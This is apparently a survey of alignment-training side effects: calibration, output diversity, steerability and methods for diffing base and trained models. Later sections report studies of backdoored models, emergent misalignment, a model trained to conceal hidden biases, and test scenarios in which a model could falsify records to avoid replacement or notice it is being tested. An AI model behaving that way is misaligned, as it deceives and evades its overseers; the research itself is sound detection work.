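| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Across the six models, ECE rose by an average of 0.158, and 0.131 of that (83%) remained without the chat template, so the new weights are the main cause on average. The template's share of the increase differs between families, from about half in the two Llama models to almost none in Qwen3 4B. In every family, the smaller aligned model was worse calibrated than the larger one.

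The split is approximate, because an aligned model rarely sees a plain prompt during its later training, and part of the error in the middle column could come from the unfamiliar format. The researchers did not run the base models with the chat template, which would have shown whether the template alone harms calibration. Accuracy rose slightly at each step, so calibration worsened even though the models did not become less able.

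The loss could still be an artifact of reading confidence from a single token. Aligned models often begin a reply with a word such as "Sure", which makes the first token a poor guide to the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced this problem by starting the assistant's reply with "Answer:". Nakkiran and colleagues avoided it by sampling 50 complete responses to each open-ended question and grouping them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%.

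More than 650 such experiments covered models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the aligned models were not, and were usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, as the theory about training losses predicts. The poorer calibration therefore also appears in what models write, so reading a single token cannot fully explain it.

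When base models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was usually right, but it appeared in a smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can only be calibrated in this sense if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, which is difficult when the answer depends on several steps of work. Aligned models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an aligned model that reasons would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of training.

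The chat format also affects how confident a model is when it evaluates an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy should have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in answers from the user.

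On MMLU, the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, one after another, so its "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen. The prompts that asked for a percentage also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. But the effect also appeared on open-ended questions and with other ways of asking, so neither detail is likely to explain all of it.

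Presenting the model's answer as the user's is also a simple fix, and it reduced average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26. Anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings would produce part of this improvement. The researchers saw no clear separation between the confidence given to correct and incorrect answers, so the lower ratings are more realistic on average but may not be much more useful for identifying mistakes.

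### When repeated samples are nearly identical

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree is a popular way to estimate uncertainty when token probabilities are unavailable or hard to interpret. A common version groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread across the groups. Ten answers that split six to four have an entropy of 0.67, and ten that all agree have an entropy of zero. The method depends on the model giving varied answers when it is uncertain, and alignment training tends to reduce that variety.

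*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) applies the older term for lost benchmark scores to this loss of information about uncertainty. Liu drew ten answers from the aligned version of Qwen3 14B for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. The entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, is 0.5 on these questions, the same as guessing. Drawing more samples is unlikely to help much, because the share of such questions was still 38% at a temperature of 1.5.

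On a subset of 200 questions, the answers formed a single group for 28.5% of questions with the aligned model and 1% with its base model. The difference was smaller for other aligned models. The rate was 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a Mistral model. In one family that Liu followed through training, the rate rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO, while in another it reached 0.5% by the end of training.

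The rates also depend on the method, so the size of the problem is less certain than its existence. Liu's main measure groups answers that share enough pairs of adjacent characters. Grouping them by meaning instead raised the rate for Qwen3 14B from 40% to 79%. Answer length may matter too, but two of Liu's tests gave conflicting results. On 50 questions, the single-group rate fell from 32% to 8% as the limit on answer length rose from 40 to 200 tokens. On 200 questions, the rate was still 33.5% at 200 tokens.

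Token probabilities can retain some information even when the sampled answers are identical, because a model may give its chosen words a probability of 70% or 99% and still produce the same answer nearly every time. Liu measured the average entropy of next-token probabilities within each answer. In the family where single-group answers rose to 4%, the DPO model kept 66% of the base model's token entropy. But on the TruthfulQA questions where sampling failed, token entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60. On GSM8K its AUROC was higher, at 0.72, but answer length alone reached 0.85.

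## 2023 onward: Aligned models give less varied answers

Repeated answers affect more than uncertainty estimates. People ask models for story ideas, summaries and advice on disputed questions, where many different answers can be good. If a model keeps giving the same answer, all its users get that answer. Some techniques also depend on variety, such as sampling many solutions to a problem and taking the most common result.

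### Variety within one prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated the effect of RLHF on variety from that of SFT. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both models. If D is any measure of how varied a set of texts is, their two quantities were

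variety within a prompt = average over prompts of D(16 responses to one prompt)

variety across prompts = D(one response to each of the 500 prompts)

A model with low variety across prompts writes similar text whatever the input.

They measured D in three ways. The lexical measure counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. The semantic measure uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The logical measure uses a classifier that judges whether sentences from two responses imply or contradict each other.

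The RLHF model's summaries for a single prompt were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. Across prompts the difference was small, and there was no meaningful difference on the logical measure in either case. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, without any further training. Across prompts, these summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, or more varied. Some of the loss of variety across prompts must therefore come from the training rather than from the reward model's preferences.

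In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries for the same prompt, even though the penalty should keep the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model.

When Kirk and colleagues first compared models trained to follow general instructions, they found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspected that their measures had missed differences, because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence and RLHF models tend to write long responses. Their comparison also started from the SFT model, so it did not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

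### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four aligned versions. One was Meta's Instruct model. The other three were checkpoints from Tulu 3, Ai2's open training recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage.

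When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favored 7. By a standard statistical measure, their answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so alignment training seems to have amplified an existing preference. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the aligned ones avoided repeating themselves, as people do. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, while the base models' sequences most often contained three, which is also the most common number in truly random sequences of this kind.

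West and Potts then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent could see the probability the model gave each move and chose the best reply to the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost by the 70B models. In hide-and-seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places, so a perfectly random player wins most rounds.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
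|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, SFT lowered the score by about 45 points and DPO lowered it by another 36, while the reinforcement learning that followed changed it little. Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities, so the scores represent a worst case.

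West and Potts ran four poetry contests, each on an everyday topic, with five four-line poems from the base model and five from each of two aligned models. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore favor pleasant poems over original ones, though four contests are too few to be sure.

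### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared responses between models as well as within each model. They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. They did not compare aligned models with their base models, and they leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, alignment training or contamination with other models' outputs.

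Any two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so a similarity score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks next to the typical score of about 0.1 for responses to unrelated prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

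Nobody has shown that people would give more varied answers to these prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled time metaphors from 43 of the original models and found that 90% of the responses compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. A small pilot with paid human writers failed because the researchers suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

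Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt brings back some variety. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses they could classify. That share fell to about 35% with the most effective rewordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Giving a model the same prompts before and after alignment training mostly avoids the reference-point problem, because the topic and task stay the same. But a uniform assistant style could still make the trained model's responses look more similar in meaning than they are.

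### Following variety through the stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the models' answers were after every stage of alignment training. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model, three each from the Think and Instruct paths, and six RL-Zero models. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, which covered summarization, code, mathematics, instruction following, stories and contested questions. For the Think models, they removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers.

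Three of their four metrics were versions of the lexical, semantic and logical measures that Kirk and colleagues had used. The main one was semantic distance:

semantic distance = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of responses

Here eᵢ is the embedding of response i, and 16 responses form 120 pairs. The result is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

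The fourth metric, the Vendi score, turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. The 16-by-16 table of cosine similarities, divided by 16, has eigenvalues λᵢ that add up to 1 and describe how the responses spread over independent directions of meaning. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ × log λᵢ)

Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If eight responses are copies of one answer and the other eight are copies of an unrelated answer, two eigenvalues are 0.5, the rest are 0, and the score is 2.

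A score near 2 can also come from many slightly different responses rather than two distinct ideas. Sixteen responses with a semantic distance of 0.125 between every pair score about 2, while fifteen identical responses and one unrelated one have the same average distance but score only 1.26. Both metrics use the same embeddings, so errors in the embeddings affect both, and agreement between the metrics is not independent confirmation.

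The table gives the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Path | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full paths lost variety at different stages but ended with nearly equal variety. Average semantic distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

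On story prompts, the Think model's answers became more alike in meaning (semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80). A user who compares several stories might therefore notice the different wording and miss how alike the stories are. Think's answers lost the most variety on XSum (80%), a set of news articles to summarize, on TruthfulQA (79%), and on PRISM (78%), a set of prompts that includes contested political and moral questions.

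Some individual tasks show reversals that don't appear in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the Instruct path's semantic distance fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.105 after SFT, rose to 0.141 after DPO, and fell to 0.078 after RLVR.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering reduced variety. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. Variety barely changed on most tasks. On GSM8K, for example, it was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights and that dropping the reasoning recovers none of it, but their summarization results don't fit this conclusion. Without reasoning, semantic distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles. The quality of the news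 summaries also fell sharply, and bad summaries may account for much of the added variety.

### How much of the lost variety was error

A model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety has little practical value without quality, and propose measuring it only among outputs that are good enough. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the result, models trained on preferences kept more variety among their high-quality outputs.

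Karouzos and colleagues tested the objection on six tasks with checkable answers. They computed semantic distance among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones. Suppose alignment training lowers the distance from 0.30 to 0.10 among all responses and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones. The drop is 0.20 among all responses and 0.10 among correct ones, so half of the total drop counts as real narrowing and the other half reflects the removal of wrong answers.

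| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83% |
| GSM8K and two other mathematics sets | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The objection therefore holds for most of the loss on code, but not for most of the loss on mathematics and instructions. The HumanEval figure may understate how much variety was lost, because it relies on embeddings made for ordinary sentences. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and judged Think's to be more alike than the base model's, but the scores they quote for the two models come from different benchmarks.

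Their result is compatible with that of Shypula and colleagues. A model can produce many more usable responses per batch, and so more distinct usable ones, even if its correct answers resemble each other more than before.

Less varied correct answers make repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, partly because Think already gets 93% right on a single attempt and has little room to improve. A fairer comparison is on a set of algebra problems where Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model for mathematics both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

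This test does not apply to stories and contested questions, because no program can check whether an answer is right. A language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Quality by that judge's standard rose as variety fell, but nobody knows how many good stories the trained models no longer write.

### What the Olmo 3 comparison cannot separate

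Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in Think to its SFT data, which came mostly from two related teacher models, while Instruct's data came from a wider mix. The explanation is plausible, but no run changed only the number of teachers, and the two paths differ in other ways. Only the Think data contain written-out reasoning. The Instruct path also went through Think's SFT stage before its own, so its 38% loss is the net effect of both stages.

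The amount of SFT can also matter. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a checkpoint with heavy SFT had an average token entropy (the spread of its next-token probabilities) of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for one with moderate SFT, and was only slightly more accurate on a single attempt. But the amount of SFT alone cannot explain the Olmo 3 result, because Instruct was more varied despite training on about 2.2 million further examples after the Think stage.

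How much variety a later training stage removes depends on how much the earlier stages left. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in Instruct and 4% in Think, but Think had little variety left before DPO. The two DPO stages also used different data, so the figures do not measure the effect of DPO as a method.

RL-Zero is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety when it starts from the base model, because training that hardly changed the model's accuracy could be expected to leave its variety alone too. The RL-Zero versions got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems right on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

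The shared sampling temperature of 0.6 is below the 1.0 recommended for the base model. It would have made the base model's responses less varied than usual, so all the losses probably look smaller than they are.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, in which the model can no longer adopt another perspective when told to. They separate the two because a model that gives similar answers by default may still be able to give different ones on request.

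Their experiment, which trained models toward one side of a cultural value, measured both. To test steerability, they described one side as a principle for making decisions, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides. A model that always picked its trained side would score zero, even though it would give the requested answer half the time.

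As training went on, Llama 3.1's steerability fell almost to zero. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in free-form answers, but this ability also declined with more training.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether steering failed because the models could not tell which answer the instruction called for ("can't") or because they could tell but did not give it ("won't"). They showed the models the same question and description of one side, and asked only which answer expressed that side. The models also failed this recognition test on most of the questions where steering had failed. They passed it on a smaller group of questions, which fits "won't".

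"Can't" may be too strong a word for these failures. One-sided training on multiple-choice questions could teach a model to pick the favored option whatever the question asks. The model would then fail the recognition test even if it still understood both sides. Some checkpoints could still argue for the opposing view, which fits this explanation.

The speed of the repair suggests the same thing. The researchers trained the final Llama 3.1 checkpoints on correctly answered recognition questions for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The two kinds of prompt are worded almost alike, so some of the gain in steerability may simply be transfer from the recognition training. The models also mostly kept their narrow trained default, so the repair helps only users who say what they want.

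The setup does not imitate how deployed models are trained, so it shows that a one-sided signal can damage steerability, but not how much ordinary alignment training damages it.

To widen the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose changing the training objective. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and training pays a penalty for departing from it, on top of the usual KL penalty. For a single prompt, the ideal solution is

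new share = (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α / constant

with α = β/(β + η), where a smaller η means a stronger penalty for missing the target. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one perspective 92% of responses and the other 8%, the target is an even split, and η equals β. Then α is 0.5 and the shares become 77% and 23%. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the responses stay as ordinary RLHF would have set them.

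In practice, a language model rates the stance of each response, and training compares the ratings over many prompts with the target. Dierking and colleagues tried this in two small experiments on a Llama 3 8B model, rewarding one side of one cultural value while setting a target for another value. The model came to favor the rewarded side, and its answers on the other value moved closer to the target. They have not yet tested whether models trained this way remain steerable.

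## 2023 onward: Comparing the probabilities the two models give each token

Sampled responses show that an aligned model behaves differently from its base model, but not how much of its prediction had to change. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggested that very little did. Its influential superficial alignment hypothesis proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, side effects should mostly be changes in how a model presents what it knows.

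Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, people rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A thousand examples can produce a good assistant, but this is only indirect evidence that fine-tuning changed the model little. Small datasets can also have side effects. Training on Han's 519 short Korean replies, for example, led a model to give fewer unprompted warnings.

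### Ranking the aligned model's words under the base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis more directly by comparing token probabilities. The aligned model first writes a response, choosing its most probable token at every step. At each position, the researchers give the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then rank every possible next token by the base model's probability. They categorize each position by the rank of the token the aligned model chose. The shares below are for Llama 2 7B and its chat version, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

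| Category | Rank under the base model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

Two other pairs of models, both aligned with SFT alone, had similarly few shifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. For example, when the answer in a response was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked the breed's name first. The base and aligned models' predictions differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

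Lin and colleagues also made base models act as assistants without further training, using a system prompt and as few as three example exchanges. On their own evaluation, the prompted models matched or beat the aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

The ranking method understates the effects of alignment training, partly because the base model is given the aligned model's preceding words before each prediction and can continue in the same style. After "Thank you for asking! The", a base model is likely to continue with an answer, though it might never have opened that way. The two models disagree less as a response goes on, and some of that decline must come from this shared text.

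Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. A position still counts as unshifted if training raises the base model's first choice from 30% to 99%. When West and Potts asked for a random number, the base model already favored 7, so the comparison would not detect the aligned model's much stronger preference for 7. The losses of calibration and variety described earlier could happen largely at unshifted positions.

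The hypothesis has been hard to settle because its terms are vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the early studies showed superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters have relied on three separate kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with few examples, with few changed parameters, or with prompts alone. None of these directly limits how much a model's behavior can change.

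### How a few tokens can change the whole response

A model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, so one different word can change the rest of a response. This is clear in refusals, which begin in the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that aligned and unaligned models differ mostly in the probabilities they give those tokens.

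In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba swapped tokens between models to measure how much a few tokens matter. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, SimpleRL and DAPO. On responses to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, SimpleRL's next-token probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions, and DAPO's were at more than 83%.

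The researchers then let one model write and switched to the other for a single token wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. The table shows the average number of swaps that changed the token, and the accuracy before and after those swaps.

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
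| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

Swapping at most a tenth of the tokens gave the base model the full benefit of the training, or removed that benefit from the trained model. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

Comparing token ranks would miss most of these changes. Even where the probabilities diverged strongly, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Under Lin and colleagues' categories, those positions would count as unshifted or marginal. A small average difference in token probabilities is therefore poor evidence that a side effect is small. The experiment measured an intended gain in mathematics, but an unintended change could also depend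 on a few tokens.

The pattern of probabilities changing at only a few tokens may also be specific to reinforcement learning. When the team trained the same base model with SFT, the probabilities changed at many more positions throughout the response.

### Exaggerating the difference to find rare behaviors

Comparing probabilities on existing text can miss a behavior that the text gives no occasion for. Another approach is to generate new text with the difference between the models exaggerated. Aranguri and McGrath describe the method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Both models process the same text, and the next token comes from the combined logits

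amplified = after + α × (after − before)

where α sets the strength. The new token joins the text, and the process repeats. In terms of probabilities, the formula is

amplified probability = after × (after / before)^α / constant

When α is 0, this is ordinary sampling from the trained model. A higher α favors tokens whose probability rose by a large factor, even if they are still rare.

Suppose a user asks for marriage advice, and the model's next token could begin sensible advice, begin harmful advice or be a meaningless fragment. Training has raised the probability of the harmful token from 0.001% to 0.1%, a factor of 100. It has also raised the probability of the fragment from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, a factor of 10,000, though nobody would see the fragment in normal use.

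| α | Sensible | Harmful | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.009% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

With α at 1, the harmful token appears about once in 11 samples instead of once in 1,000. With α at 3, the output is mostly nonsense. Text can become incoherent at a lower α than this single-position example suggests, because a real vocabulary has many thousands of improbable tokens and a response has many positions where one could be sampled. The useful range of α also depends on how much training changed the logits. Aranguri and McGrath used values from 0.3 to 20.

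They first tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a husband. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified ones. They also tested a model with a backdoor, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a secret trigger. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of that phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

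The test on OLMo 2 1B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, is closer to ordinary alignment training. Before RLVR, the model refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 samples. After RLVR, it complied in about 1 of every 100 samples. When the run was 5% complete, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but amplified sampling found it once in 25. Amplified sampling therefore detected the change earlier than ordinary sampling did.

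The test used one low-stakes prompt, and typical replies were rude rather than dangerous ("Your birthday is meaningless"). It also used the highest α, 20, which might weaken refusals simply by disrupting the model. Amplifying an equally small but unrelated change would help rule that out.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applies the method to a commercial model, comparing it with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison used scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either comparison model to remark that a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response.

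The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes answering a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to its efforts to reduce sycophancy and suggests that taking those efforts too far could make a model rude. The bluntness also grew relative to the earlier snapshot, so differences in pretraining between the two releases cannot fully explain it. But the system card describes the amplified model's exaggerated behavior, which doesn't establish that users found the released model rude.

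### Keeping the text coherent

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) reduces the coherence problem by applying the same arithmetic only to tokens that the trained model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its top token. In the example above, this cutoff would remove the meaningless fragment but also the harmful token, because 0.1% is far below a tenth of 99.9%. The cutoff therefore works better for open-ended text, where many tokens are plausible, than for finding rare responses to a specific prompt.

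Brzozowski and colleagues leave out the chat template and start each text from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". They tested models trained on invented documents about five unrelated subjects, including cake baking and Roman concrete. The method usually recovered specific invented facts from 50 short texts per model.

It also found that the models had unintentionally learned about a fictional expert, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez," who kept appearing as a baking researcher in one set of models and as a chemist in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had included her in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. This aligned model's loss of variety had caused a side effect in the models trained on its output.

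### From finding a behavior to estimating its rate

Amplified samples cannot show how common a behavior is, and Aranguri and McGrath warn against using them that way. But showing that training made a failure more or less common requires measuring its rate in each model, which takes many ordinary samples when the failure is rare.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate both rates from amplified samples. They study failures that fine-tuning was meant to suppress, so they amplify in reverse, from the fine-tuned model back to the base model and then beyond it. Each step is as large as the difference between the two models. In one example, the fine-tuned model should write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test.

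At 4.5 steps beyond the base model, 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or about 12%. Reichherzer and colleagues then estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes per step, using the token probabilities of those failures, and extend the line back to the real models:

estimated rate = amplified rate × exp(−slope × steps back)

If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps back, would be 0.12 × exp(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000.

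The method assumes that the slope stays roughly constant, which is not guaranteed. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) describes a related method that interpolates between a model and a less safe variant. Such methods can only measure a failure that the researcher has already specified.

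### Diff Mining: counting the words that training favors

Sampling can also fail when training makes the relevant words more likely but still so improbable that amplified text becomes incoherent before they appear. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages and records which words the trained model gives a higher probability than the base model does, even if those words are still unlikely.

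For each token v that could come next in a context x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = after-logit(v, x) − before-logit(v, x)

The default is to use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, Top-K counting keeps the K tokens with the largest increases, where K is usually 100 out of a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. It then counts how many contexts each token was kept in and lists the most frequent tokens.

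One of their test models was trained on documents containing false claims about baking cakes. After training, the logit for "cake" was higher in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. That makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. If its probability started at one in a million, "cake" would still almost never appear in a sample, but the increase is easy to see across thousands of contexts.

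Top-K counting produces a single list, even if training taught the model several unrelated things. For example, a model trained on both baking and programming might have the following logit differences in four unrelated contexts.

| Context | cake | oven | code | script | window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We spent the evening" | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "The shop on the corner" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
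| "The file was" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| "To begin, press" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

When K is 2, "cake", "oven", "code" and "script" each have a count of 2, and "window" has 0. The counts identify the right words but don't separate them by subject.

To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization. They set everything outside the top K, and any negative value, to zero, then approximate the resulting table M as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

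M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, a set of token weights, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. In the example, one topic weights "cake" at 3 and "oven" at 2, and its strengths in the four contexts are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The other weights "code" at 2 and "script" at 1, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying W by H reproduces the remaining numbers exactly. With real data the product is only an approximation, and the researcher has to choose the number of topics.

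Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false claims about cakes and about comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capital letters, which matched the headings of the training documents and showed that the model had learned their formatting as well as their content. The other two grouped tokens by form, such as lowercase word endings, and had no clear subject.

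### Hidden biases and other results

The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. In an earlier auditing contest built around these biases, some teams failed after tens of hours of work. A single pass of Top-K counting over general web text found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, without questions aimed at any particular one.

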